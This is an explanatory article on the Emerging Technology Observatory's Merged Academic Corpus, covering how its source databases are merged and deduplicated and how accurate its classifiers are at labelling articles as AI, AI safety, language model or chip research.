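# The Emerging Technology Observatory's Merged Academic Corpus and How It Classifies Research

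## What the corpus contains and how its records are merged

The Merged Academic Corpus is a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, builds it by pulling records from several bibliographic databases and merging those that describe the same article. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) recall in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that when CSET opened in 2019, it had no ready way to identify research relevant to AI. CSET developed the corpus and its article labels in response to that problem.

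The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data platform, launched in September 2022 and offers free tools built on the corpus. The Map of Science groups the literature into clusters of related articles. The Research Almanac charts who publishes how much on subjects such as robotics or AI safety, and the Country Activity Tracker compares countries' AI research. Another tool, PARAT, covered companies until ETO retired it in March 2026. The raw corpus is not public because commercial providers license part of the data. To check a figure, an outsider has to rely on ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, some public code and a few papers.

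The corpus uses "article" loosely to cover journal papers, conference papers, preprints, working papers and books. According to CSET's *Article Linking*, the description that accompanies the public merging code, the developers leave out datasets, peer reviews and grants from one source, and datasets, editorials, letters, news and reviews from another.

Merging sources mostly adds information about each article rather than making the corpus larger. One database, The Lens, already has 279,978,984 scholarly records according to UW-Madison Libraries' *The Lens Data*. That is about as many as the whole corpus holds, though it counts raw records, including some duplicates. The Lens also tracks which patents cite a paper, while Semantic Scholar and the preprint server arXiv supply full texts. If one database lacks an abstract or author list, another may have it. CSET acknowledges that other sources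 already cover arXiv well, but keeps it partly for the full text.

ETO's subject labels come from classifiers, models that predict from an article's text whether it belongs to a subject. Many of them use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists. Suppose that 100 AI papers exist and a classifier flags 90 papers as AI, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged papers that are about AI, is 80/90, or 89%. Its recall, the share of AI papers that it flags, is 80/100, or 80%. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 84%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a model that flagged all 10,000 papers in a collection with 100 AI papers would have perfect recall but 1% precision and an F1 of 2%.

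### The source databases

*Multi-label Classification of Scientific Research Documents Across Domains and Languages* (Toney-Wails and Dunham, 2022) lists six databases behind the corpus at that time, four of which are no longer included. Web of Science and Dimensions are commercial indexes. Microsoft Academic Graph was Microsoft's index of the literature, arXiv holds preprints, and Papers with Code was a free catalogue of machine learning papers and related resources. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the largest provider of digitized academic content in China.

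| Database | 2022 | December 2023 | 2026 | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Academic Graph | yes | no | no | reached end of life in 2021 |
| Dimensions | yes | no | no | none given |
| CNKI | yes | no | no | ETO lost access |
| Web of Science | yes | yes | no | ETO's move toward open data |
| arXiv | yes | yes | yes | |
| Papers with Code | yes | yes | unclear | none given |
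| OpenAlex | no | yes | yes | |
| Semantic Scholar | no | yes | yes | |
| The Lens | no | yes | yes | |

Microsoft Academic Graph ended in 2021, according to *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), and OpenAlex, a large open database of scholarly works, took over its role. The Emerging Technology Observatory's December 2023 post, *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements*, no longer lists Dimensions as a source and does not comment on the change.

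The corpus stopped including Web of Science in October 2025. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this removed roughly 7% of the corpus's publications. The staff checked that the loss was fairly uniform across regions and fields and found no notable effect on aggregate figures. This is more reassuring for world totals than for a small country or a narrow field, since the announcement gives no breakdown.

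ETO's documentation is inconsistent about Papers with Code. As of August 2026, the documentation for the corpus still lists it as a source, but the July 2026 *Documentation* for the cluster dataset lists only The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv. The effect on counts is probably small, because the other databases are far larger and also cover machine learning.

### The loss of CNKI

CNKI is the source whose loss changes what the corpus can measure. According to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023), CNKI holds more than 90% of the scholarly publications that appear in China.

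*The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Council on East Asian Libraries, 2023) reports that China's internet regulator imposed new oversight requirements on parts of CNKI in March 2023. From 1 April, users abroad could no longer download the full text of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. CSET received its CNKI data through East View, which distributes CNKI in North America and Britain. By December 2023, ETO was telling users it could no longer integrate the data.

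ETO has not said which particular act ended its supply. The April suspension may well be part of the cause, but it is an imperfect explanation. The four suspended types did not include journal articles, though copyright disputes had already restricted some journals. The suspension also concerned full-text downloads, whereas the corpus relies mainly on titles, abstracts and other metadata.

Library users later regained access. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), updated in April 2024, lists theses, proceedings and statistical yearbooks as available again, and the California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* reports the same for the University of California. However, ETO still states that it and many other organizations outside China cannot access the China-based sources included in earlier versions of the corpus.

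How much Chinese-language literature went missing? Three published figures bear on this, and they do not share a denominator:

- In 2022 Toney-Wails and Dunham counted 44.2 million Chinese documents next to 184.4 million English ones.
- In 2023 Schoeberl and colleagues found Chinese text in 21% of 72.6 million articles. They had kept only articles from 2010 onward with at least one citation link to another article.
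- ETO now reports Chinese as the most common language after English for abstracts, at 3%. About half of the articles have no abstract in any language.

So it would be wrong to say that the Chinese share fell from 21% to 3%. ETO also reports that Japanese, at 5%, is the most common title language after English, so at most 14 million of the 280 million articles have Chinese titles. The 3% with Chinese abstracts come to a little over 8 million. Even if no article had both, about 22 million would have Chinese text, half the 2022 count. The true figure is likely lower, because most articles with a Chinese abstract presumably have a Chinese title too.

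What remains of Chinese research is mainly the part that appears in the international databases, much of it in English. This is still a lot: ETO counted over 16 million publications with a Chinese affiliation in the Map of Science after CNKI had gone. A laboratory in Shanghai that publishes in English-language journals keeps its place in the corpus, while a researcher who writes for domestic journals may vanish from it. A count of China's total research output from the corpus is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and a comparison across the 2023 break mixes two different collections. (China's share of AI research also moves with the method used to label articles as AI.)

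### Joining duplicate records

The same article often appears in several databases, or several times in one. The databases don't share an identifier, so CSET must infer from the metadata which records describe the same article.

CSET first normalizes the text. It converts titles, abstracts and author names to a standard Unicode form and removes accents, HTML tags, copyright signs, punctuation, numbers and white space. "Deep Learning: A Survey" becomes "DeepLearningASurvey". Titles that differ only in how two databases typeset them then match exactly.

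Next, CSET excludes from matching any title, abstract or DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article) that occurs more than 10 times in the corpus. Otherwise, common titles like "Introduction" would cause thousands of unrelated items to be merged. ETO's documentation describes this step as a filter on whole articles. The code's description and Aiken and colleagues both describe a filter on the values alone, so an article called "Introduction" could still match through its abstract. The second reading makes more sense, and two sources support it.

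CSET then treats two records as the same article if any of these conditions holds, ignoring empty fields:

- They agree on at least two of title, abstract, list of references and DOI.
- They agree on one of those four, and also on the year or on the authors' surnames.
- They come from the same year and their titles and abstracts are nearly identical.

For the last condition, CSET uses simhash, which turns a text into a short fingerprint so that similar texts get similar fingerprints. CSET joins the title and abstract into one string, computes the fingerprint from overlapping runs of three characters, and accepts a pair if the fingerprints differ in at most two places. It also accepts links the vendors provide between databases.

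The 2022 rule was stricter. Toney-Wails and Dunham describe six identifiers (the four above, plus year and author names), of which any three had to match before the simhash step. Any three of the six include at least one of the main four and another identifier, so every pair that met the old condition also meets the new one, leaving aside the filter on common values. But two records that share only a title and a year now merge, and in 2022 they did not. The change was probably meant for records with thin metadata, since a record with little more than a title and a year could never reach three matches. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Our roadmap for the Map of Science and Merged Academic Corpus*, from the fall of 2022, the staff said they wanted fewer missed duplicates and fewer false merges. The looser rule helps reduce missed duplicates, and the filter on common values is presumably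 there to limit false merges.

A paper may appear on arXiv in 2022 and then in a journal in 2023, where it has a new DOI and a reworked abstract. The corpus still correctly merges the two records into one article, because the same title and author surnames are enough for a match.

The merge fails if the journal version also has a new title and a revised reference list, because none of the four main fields match. The simhash step might have detected the similarity, but it compares only records from the same year. Unless a vendor has linked the two versions, the corpus counts the paper twice and splits its citations between the copies.

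Removing numbers from titles can cause the opposite error, merging two separate papers into one. If a study appears in two installments in the same year, "Part 1" and "Part 2", normalization leaves both with the same title, ending in "Part". Because the year also matches, the rule merges them, even if their DOIs and abstracts differ, since it counts matches and does not penalize conflicts. "Part I" and "Part II" would stay separate because normalization keeps letters. This case is inferred from the published rule, and CSET has not reported it as an error. According to both ETO's documentation and the 2022 paper, normalization removes numbers, but the code's description mentions only white space, punctuation and "other artifacts", so it is unclear from that description whether the current code still does.

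Annual surveys with the year in their titles run the same risk when they have the same authors each year. If CSET counts titles after normalizing them, the cut-off at 10 would protect the longer series.

CSET chose its merging method by testing variants against pairs of records that human annotators had judged to be either the same article or merely similar ones, which is the right kind of test. ETO said in 2022 that the rates of both kinds of merging error were low, but its documentation gives no precision or recall for this step, so outsiders can't tell how common the errors are. They should be most common where metadata is poor, and where one database has a title in Chinese or Japanese and another has it in English. They hardly matter in a count of millions of articles, but a list of one institute's papers is worth checking by hand.

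### Settling conflicts and filling gaps

After CSET groups the records, it assigns the merged article the earliest year listed in any source and the most recently published title and abstract in each language. An article can therefore have the date of its preprint and the text of its final version. For example, a paper posted in December 2022 and published in 2024 counts toward 2022.

ETO merges venue names more crudely. When sources disagree, it keeps the name that comes last in dictionary order, a choice it calls semi-arbitrary. This rule picks *Neural Computation* over arXiv, but it also picks *SSRN Electronic Journal*, a preprint series, over *Econometrica*. It can therefore affect counts of a journal's output and attempts to separate preprints from published work. A quarter of all articles have no venue in any source.

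ETO also reports that 51% of articles have no abstract and 21% list no authors. Only 3% lack a title, but just 68% have one in English. The missing abstracts also affect classification, because ETO's classifiers use titles and abstracts, and for about half of the corpus they have at most a title.

In October 2025, CSET substantially revised how it identifies organizations and countries. It had mostly relied on affiliations already cleaned by its sources. It now processes the raw affiliations with its own system, which unifies variant names and links them where possible to the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open register of research institutions. ETO says the new system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organization affiliations, but also lowered some publication counts by correcting wrong affiliations. Country figures saved before the revision therefore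 should not be combined in one series with figures saved after it.

The corpus still has no country for 28% of distinct organizations. The share of articles without a country may differ, because a university that appears on 100,000 papers counts the same in this figure as an institute that appears on one. The nearest published figure for articles is older. Schoeberl and colleagues had an affiliation for 77% of their 72.6 million articles and no known country for 23%.

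Three conventions can affect counts by organization, country or sector. CSET does not combine subsidiaries with their parent organizations, so a total for Google requires adding up separate entries such as "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services". Territories and special administrative regions may appear separately from the states they belong to, so a figure for China may not include Hong Kong. CSET takes an organization's type (company, university, government or nonprofit) only from ROR. Organizations without a ROR identifier have no type, so a count of industry research probably misses small firms.

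### The lag in recent years

CSET's pipelines normally run every week, but the databases that feed them update anywhere from daily to quarterly, and publications and their metadata take time to reach those databases. As a conservative rule, ETO tells users to treat the most recent two years as possibly incomplete. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Map of Science puts the corpus at over 287 million publications and advises caution about the last one to two years.

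ETO itself shows some caution about recent years. Its 2026 post, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, extends the Almanac's figures only to 2024. Counts for older years also rise as late records arrive, so a count for 2023 taken in early 2024 will be lower than one taken today, even if no method has changed. For now, an apparent drop in publications in 2025 or 2026 is more likely to come from late records than from less research.

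## Labelling articles as AI, vision, language, robotics or cybersecurity research

After merging the records, CSET has to decide which articles are about AI, and there is no accepted way to do this. According to ETO's *New features*, a post about later additions to the labels, catalogues mostly sort research into traditional disciplines, keyword searches fail when researchers change their vocabulary, and experts can't read millions of articles.

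ETO therefore trains a model to reproduce the subject tags on arXiv instead of writing its own definition of AI for this label. On arXiv, authors choose categories for their own papers and editors review the choices. Dunham, Melot and Murdick describe the original version of the model in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2021), first posted in February 2020. They count a paper as AI if it is tagged with any of six arXiv categories: Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, Computation and Language (arXiv's name for natural language processing), Multiagent Systems, and Robotics.

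All other arXiv papers serve as non-AI examples for training the model, including some from closely related fields. Of the papers filed mainly under Neural and Evolutionary Computing, which is not one of the six categories, 39% also had one of the six tags, and the rest were used as non-AI examples. The same was true of Information Retrieval, where 42% had one of the tags.

### The case for and against arXiv's tags

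The main argument for this approach is that thousands of researchers keep the definition current at no cost to CSET. Defining a field by keywords instead is laborious. Dunham and colleagues recount that the publisher Elsevier reduced 800,000 candidate keywords to 797 for a study of AI, and its outside experts still couldn't agree on a representative set. Keywords also become dated. CSET's list from spring 2019 worked best on papers from 2019 and steadily worse on older ones.

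But the definition changes only when CSET retrains the model. The arXiv data in *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) date from October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 version of the classifier has a test set of the same size and composition as the paper's. ETO's documentation gives no date for the latest retraining.

The model also reflects arXiv's coverage and its authors' habits. Physics, mathematics and computer science dominate the site, and Dunham and colleagues say they wanted to cover agriculture and medicine but could not find them there. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepDiveAI*, object that papers labelled "AI" leave out much of the work that combines AI with other fields. The objection is only partly fair to ETO, because its models also label articles from outside arXiv. Still, a hospital's study of an AI diagnostic tool may be quite different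 from anything in the model's training data.

About 80% of the AI papers in the 2022 training data were from 2018 or later, so the model labels articles from 2010 according to a mostly recent idea of AI. For studying trends over time, Dunham and colleagues suggest comparing the results with those of models trained on separate periods.

### How an article gets its labels

The Emerging Technology Observatory describes the current procedure in three steps:

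1. CSET trains a separate model for each of AI, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics and cybersecurity, using the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers.
2. It runs every model on the other articles in the corpus that date from 2010 or later and have an English title or abstract.
3. It adds the AI label to any article that has a vision, language or robotics label but that the AI model rejected.

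CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* notes that an article can have several labels, because the models work independently. A paper on a robot that follows spoken instructions could be labelled as AI, language and robotics research. An article labelled as cybersecurity research is not automatically labelled as AI research.

The third step can only add AI labels, so it should raise recall and may lower precision. The published scores appear to measure the AI model's performance before this step. They also come from tests on arXiv papers, which have abstracts, while about half of the articles in the corpus have none. The model presumably does worse when it has only a title, but CSET has not published a test of this.

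The first models used SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on the full text of 1.14 million scientific papers. CSET later switched to SPECTER, which builds on SciBERT by also learning from citations, so papers linked by citation get similar embeddings. CSET fine-tuned both models by training them further on arXiv papers with known tags.

Switching from SciBERT to SPECTER made little difference to accuracy. When Toney-Wails and colleagues trained both on the same 10% sample of the arXiv data, SciBERT had an F1 of 87% and SPECTER 88%. Schoeberl and colleagues say the newer model is more efficient, and also attribute its better scores to the growth of arXiv, where the number of papers with AI tags had risen by 130% since 2019.

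### Accuracy on arXiv papers

The tests below, other than those for cybersecurity, use arXiv papers that CSET held back from training. The source for the cybersecurity scores does not describe the test set.

| Year published | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CSET keywords for AI | 76% | 43% | 55% |
| 2020 | Adapted Elsevier method for AI | 74% | 49% | 59% |
| 2020 | SciBERT, AI | 83% | 85% | 84% |
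| 2020 | SciBERT, natural language processing | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 2020 | SciBERT, computer vision | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| 2020 | SciBERT, robotics | 78% | 73% | 75% |
| 2020 | SciBERT, machine learning | 79% | 47% | 59% |
| 2023 | SPECTER, AI | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| 2024 | SPECTER, cybersecurity | 80% | 75% | 77% |

The Elsevier row shows results for CSET's adaptation, which feeds keyword counts into a simple classifier trained on arXiv, so it doesn't measure the performance of Elsevier's original. The adaptation's F1 is 66% in the paper's introduction but 59% in the results section and table. The machine learning model's weak performance matters little now because ETO has no separate label for that subject.

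The latest published scores for vision, language and robotics appear to be from 2020, and ETO has since replaced the models that were scored. ETO's documentation still refers readers to the 2020 and 2024 papers for details of the method.

The cybersecurity model scores lower than the current AI model. It misses one in four relevant papers (a recall of 75%), and one in five of the papers it flags is irrelevant. Aiken and colleagues found 507,828 cybersecurity articles from 2010 onward. arXiv's nearest category is Cryptography and Security, so the cybersecurity label presumably includes theoretical cryptography that some users wouldn't call cybersecurity.

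### Four methods, four collections

In 2023 Schoeberl and colleagues compared four methods of identifying AI research by applying them to the same 72.6 million articles. The first searched for 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords. The second accepted an article if AI or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring research fields. The third used the arXiv-trained classifier. The fourth accepted every article in a research cluster if most of the cluster's English and Chinese articles appeared to be about AI.

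| Method | Articles labelled AI | Chinese affiliation | US affiliation | Recall on AI conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.5 million | 44% | 13% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Field scores | 2.7 million | 41% | 13% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.7 million | 38% | 14% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Clusters | 1.7 million | 35% | 13% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

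About 5 million articles counted as AI under at least one method, 2.6 million under two or more, and only 595,000 under all four. Field scores and the arXiv classifier each identified 2.7 million articles, but only 56% of them were the same. Agreement between two published totals is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

China's share varied by nine percentage points across the methods, while the US share barely changed. Language probably explains much of this, because the methods that found the most articles with Chinese text also gave China the largest share. Some Chinese text appeared in 26% of the keyword results, against 16% of the cluster results. The comparison predates the loss of CNKI, so the spread may be smaller now. The shares themselves are also out of date, but differences in method can still distort comparisons between ETO's country shares and figures from another source.

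The arXiv test favours the arXiv classifier, because the classifier was trained on the same tags that define the right answers. The cluster method shares some of this advantage, since it used the 2019 version of the classifier to decide which clusters were about AI. The conference test is therefore a more informative comparison, but it isn't fully independent either, because the classifier's training data included many of the conference papers.

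### Papers from AI conferences

The conference test used 88,305 papers from 13 leading venues. Among the papers that the arXiv classifier missed were:

- a study of private data release for data mining (2011)
- a measurement of the Silk Road online drug market (2013)
- a paper on selection bias in causal inference (2014)
- mathematical papers on greedy maximization (2017) and distributed optimization (2018)

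Leaving the Silk Road study out of AI is hard to call an error, since it appeared at a web conference that the test counts as an AI venue. The optimization papers, which appeared at two of the main machine learning conferences, have a better claim to the AI label. So 100% is not the right target, and the classifier's real recall on AI research at these venues is probably somewhat above 81%.

In 2024 Toney-Wails and colleagues tried replacing arXiv's tags with labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which they first tested on arXiv papers. The best prompt told the model to act as an expert and to choose "AI" only when confident. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with arXiv's tags 94% of the time, though, as the researchers acknowledge, it may have seen the papers and their tags in training. They then trained a new SPECTER classifier on GPT labels for about 76,000 articles sampled from OpenAlex.

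The GPT-trained classifier labelled 82% of about 50,800 papers from the same 13 conferences as AI research, and the arXiv-trained classifier labelled 73%. The difference varied widely between conferences. For SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, the figures were 59% and 21%, which fits CSET's decision to leave the information retrieval category out of its definition. For AAAI, a general AI conference, they were 89% and 88%.

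Every paper in the test counts as AI, so the test can't reveal false positives and doesn't show that the GPT-trained classifier is better. On a mixed test set from OpenAlex with just 276 AI papers, that classifier had 92% recall but only 70% precision, measured against GPT's own labels. Newer models have long since replaced both chatbots, and a repeat with current models might well do better.

The arXiv classifier also scored 81% in 2023 but 73% in 2024, and *AI on AI* does not discuss the difference. The two studies report the same test set and the same precision and recall on arXiv, so they probably used the same model. Their conference collections differ, however, and the smaller one has only 64 papers from ECCV, a major vision conference. If the smaller collection is part of the larger one, the classifier must have found about 92% of the other 37,500 papers. It found 90% at one vision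 conference and 93% at one language conference, so this is possible if nearly all of those other papers came from similar venues. Until the difference is explained, it is safer to quote a range of 73% to 81%.

### Precision outside arXiv

Precision depends on how common AI papers are in a collection, and they are far more common on arXiv than in science as a whole. The 89% precision measured on arXiv therefore does not mean that 89% of the articles labelled as AI in the corpus are about AI.

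The test set has 234,353 papers, of which 37,136, or 16%, are AI research. With a recall of 87%, the classifier finds about 32,300 of them. Its precision of 89% means it also wrongly flags about 4,000 of the 197,217 other papers, or 2%.

If the same rates held in a collection of 10,000 papers, 4% of them about AI, the classifier would find 348 of the 400 AI papers. It would also wrongly flag about 194 (2%) of the other 9,600, so its precision would be 348 out of 542, or 64%. The 4% share is close to the estimate of 3.8% that Toney-Wails and colleagues cite for the scientific literature. The actual share may be even lower. GPT labelled only 2.4% of the OpenAlex sample as AI, and at that rate precision would be about 51%.

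About 10% of the arXiv papers in the 2020 study were AI papers, and by the same calculation, that model's scores imply that it also wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. The rise in precision since then, from 83% to 89%, could therefore come entirely from the growing share of AI papers on arXiv, even if the model got no better at rejecting other papers. Recall did improve, from 85% to 87%.

The true precision in the corpus may well be higher than 64%. Most non-AI papers on arXiv come from neighbouring technical fields and are easy to mistake for AI research, whereas a paper on bacteria should be easy to reject. Dunham and colleagues ran their six subject models on Web of Science and found that no model flagged more than about 1% of papers in microbiology, chemistry or astronomy. Some of those flags were presumably correct. The overlap between methods is also somewhat reassuring. In 2023, only 23%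 of the arXiv classifier's results had no support from any of the other three methods, whereas a precision of 64% would mean that 36% were wrong.

Neither point is conclusive. The methods can make the same mistakes, such as treating all image processing as AI, and the cluster method partly relies on an earlier version of the classifier. The Web of Science exercise used the old SciBERT models and left out the categories least like arXiv, where nobody knows how the model behaves. The vision model flagged 12% of optics papers and 17% of microscopy papers, but without human labels it is impossible to tell how many of these were errors.

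No published test settles how accurate the AI labels are, although one would take fairly little work. ETO releases its labels for OpenAlex, so anyone could draw 400 AI-labelled articles at random and have experts read the abstracts. This would measure precision to within about five percentage points. Recall would be harder to measure, because most of the articles the experts read would be unrelated to AI.

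### Articles without English text

The models classify only English text. About a third of the corpus has no English title, and those articles get a label only if they have an English abstract. In the open label file, the Emerging Technology Observatory leaves the AI field empty for articles the models could not classify. Users who count an empty field as "not AI" will understate AI's share of research in countries where researchers publish in other languages.

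In 2023, Schoeberl and colleagues advised using the classifier on English text and a keyword search on Chinese text for work that includes Chinese articles. They had not tested the Chinese keywords, and they recommended careful manual review because the English keywords had performed poorly. ETO's description of its current labels does not mention a Chinese keyword search. Adding one now would find far fewer additional relevant articles than it would have in 2023, because the corpus has since lost most of its Chinese-language sources.

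### Outside counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies by other groups confirm how much the results depend on the method, though they do not test ETO's classifier. According to its methodological note *OpenAlex*, the OECD's AI observatory counts papers that OpenAlex automatically tags as artificial intelligence or machine learning. It includes a paper on vision or language only if the paper also has one of those two tags, whereas ETO adds the AI label to all vision and language papers. The OECD calls its results conservative. The conference test is consistent with this, since a classifier that Toney-Wails and colleagues trained on OpenAlex tags found only 48% of the papers.

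OpenAlex also has a newer scheme of topics, which defines AI differently. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) lists the topics in its Artificial Intelligence subfield, which include "Internet Traffic Analysis and Secure E-voting" and "Linguistic Studies and Language Acquisition". *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) instead searches OpenAlex for keywords and then uses a language model pipeline to remove false positives, because it studies scientists who use AI. Zhou and colleagues counted 4.4 million AI papers from 1956 to 2023. Their final model had a recall of 99% but a precision of 77% on computing papers that experts had labelled, so it tends to include too many papers.

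The country figures differ even more. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses the OECD's data and puts mainland China at nearly 36% of AI publications in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which applies a different classifier to English-language computer science papers in OpenAlex, puts China at 17.8% for 2024.

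Much of this gap comes from how the two sources count papers by country, not from what they count as AI. Stanford HAI includes papers with no known country in its total, and they make up 39.3% of it. Without them, China's share would be about 29%. Hung counts only papers with a known affiliation, about half of the total, and divides each paper among its authors, while Stanford HAI counts a paper once for each country on it. A country share from ETO can be compared with either figure only after adjusting for these choices and for differences in what is labelled AI.

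## Labelling AI safety, language models, chips and academic fields

arXiv has no category for AI safety, large language models, or chip design and fabrication as a whole, so copying its categories doesn't work for these subjects. ETO's staff wrote a definition of AI safety and trained a classifier to apply it. CSET prompts a commercial language model to identify articles about language models and chips. Academic fields such as surgery or media studies are too numerous to handle one by one, so CSET compares each article with Wikipedia's text on each field.

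### What counts as AI safety

ETO published its definition in a June 2023 post, *How we define "AI safety research" in our tools*. To qualify, an article must focus on making AI systems do what their makers intend in real-world use, with minimal harmful side effects.

| Normally counts | Normally does not count |
|---|---|
| Robustness to malicious or unfamiliar inputs | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
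| Explainability | Theories of what fairness should mean |
| Misspecified goals and alignment with human values | Research agendas and surveys of researchers |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their data | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Monitoring, control and testing of deployed systems | Most public policy research |
| AI systems that work well with people | AI for preventing crime or cyber intrusions |

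ETO's definition of AI safety research is broad on engineering and much narrower on society and policy. It includes a study that explains why a tumour detector flagged a scan, even if the researchers don't think of it as safety research, but excludes one on how mass deployment of AI might destabilize governments, because the harm is indirect. As a count of research on catastrophic risks from AI, ETO's total therefore includes many irrelevant articles and omits some relevant ones. ETO says that the definition is broad by design and that its figures may not suit people with a narrower idea of the field.

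ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (April 2025) counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. ETO's Research Almanac has newer figures, for 2019 to 2024. It attributes 11,829 AI safety articles, or 21% of the total, to the United States, so the total must be about 56,000. ETO does not break down either total by topic, so it is unclear how much of this work concerns alignment rather than explainability or bias.

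The US figures are also inconsistent. In the April 2025 post, American organizations had 30% of the articles, or about 13,500. The newer count is about 1,700 lower, although the only change in the years covered is that 2024 replaced 2018. If the data were otherwise unchanged, US researchers would have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018, yet ETO reports that their output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024. The most likely cause is the revision of affiliations in October 2025, though ETO has not said so. The fall from 30% to 21% is therefore poor evidence of a real decline in the US share of safety research.

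### Training the AI safety classifier

ETO trained the classifier by weak supervision, in which people write many rough rules and software combines them into training labels. This takes far less reading than labelling every training article by hand. The Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation describes the procedure:

1. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. They had drawn these from the corpus's AI articles and from conferences, workshops and repositories with a connection to safety.
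2. They added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split the data into 15% for developing rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
3. They assembled 83 rules. Of these, 69 look for keywords, text patterns or publication dates, and 14 depend on which group of similarly worded articles an article belongs to.
4. Snorkel Flow, a commercial platform for this kind of work, combined the results of the rules into a "weak" label for each article.
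5. They used the weak labels to train a logistic regression model, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence and converts the sum into a probability.

To give two invented examples that follow the definition, one rule might mark an article as safety research if its title contains "adversarial examples", and another might mark it as unrelated if the abstract is about crime prevention. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision on the development articles. Of those articles, 99% matched at least one rule, and the average was about five. The rules conflicted on 10.5% of the articles.

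Some rules use the publication year as evidence. If this makes recent articles more likely to get the label, part of the growth that people measure with it comes from the labelling method. The size of this effect depends on which features the final model uses, and ETO does not list them. Its documentation also mentions no retraining since 2023, so the model may miss safety research that uses newer vocabulary.

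### How accurate is the AI safety label?

On the validation articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8% and an F1 of 76.3%. If these rates held in the corpus, about 731 of every 1,000 articles labelled as AI safety would be labelled correctly and 269 incorrectly, and the classifier would miss about 185 other AI safety articles. A count of AI safety articles would be about 9% too high because these errors partly cancel, but a list of them would still include the incorrectly labelled articles and omit the missed ones.

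An article must also have the general AI label to count as AI safety. The AI classifier has a recall of 87% on arXiv papers, so if the two models' misses were independent, their combined recall would be about 69% (0.87 × 0.798). This is a rough estimate from the published scores, and nobody has measured it. The misses may well overlap, since both models could miss a paper on training hospital staff to use AI, and that would make combined recall higher. But the AI classifier may do worse on safety research than on arXiv papers in general, which would lower it.

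ETO also reports an F1 of 82.5%, but this is the average of the F1 scores for safety articles and for all other articles. The F1 for the other articles must therefore be 88.7%, and the scores are consistent only if about 31% of the validation articles were about AI safety. The model must also have wrongly flagged about 13% of the other articles as safety research.

That is very different from the corpus, where the model labels about 2% of AI articles as safety research. It would label far more if it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary AI papers. The validation articles were evidently harder to classify, which makes sense because staff had looked for articles that might be relevant.

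Still, as with the AI label, even a small error rate can make many of the labels wrong when relevant papers are rare. If the model wrongly flags 1% of ordinary AI papers, about half of its safety labels are wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.2%, about a tenth are. The 73.1% precision is therefore not a reliable estimate of precision in the corpus, which could be higher or lower.

The validation sample was also small. If it contained 15% of the hand-labelled articles, it had about 420, roughly 130 of them about AI safety. Precision and recall would then each have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

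The definition is also hard to apply consistently. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. If both sides marked about 31% of articles as safety research, they would have agreed on 57% by chance. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definition, which includes interventions "related to AI governance" but makes public policy research unlikely to count.

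By the same calculation, the classifier agreed with the staff's labels on about 85% of the validation articles, more often than the second group of researchers did. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that the model has learned how ETO's staff label articles and that other informed readers would label some of them differently.

### Language models and chips

In December 2024, ETO added labels for large language models and for chip design and fabrication. According to Aiken and colleagues, CSET used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, with two prompts. With the first, the model summarizes a paper's title and abstract in one sentence that covers the motivation, problem and methods. With the second, it classifies that summary as relevant to the development of language models, to chip design and fabrication, or to neither.

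This approach is called zero-shot because the model gets no training on labelled examples. CSET needed a small set of hand-labelled papers to develop the prompts and a larger random sample to test them. The drawback of the two steps is that the second prompt works only from the summary. If a paper adapts a language model to predict chemical reactions and the summary covers the chemistry but omits the language model, the classification can't take the language model into account.

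Running a commercial model on every article would be expensive, so ETO first filters the corpus, using the same date and language limits as for the AI label. An article can count as language model research only if it also has the AI label, and as chip research only if chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science is among its three highest-scoring disciplines.

| Subject | Year | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied error in the total |
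|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2023 | 73% | 80% | 76% | 9% too high |
| Language model development | 2024 | 88% | 100% | 93% | 14% too high |
| Chip design and fabrication | 2024 | 86% | 73% | 79% | 15% too low |

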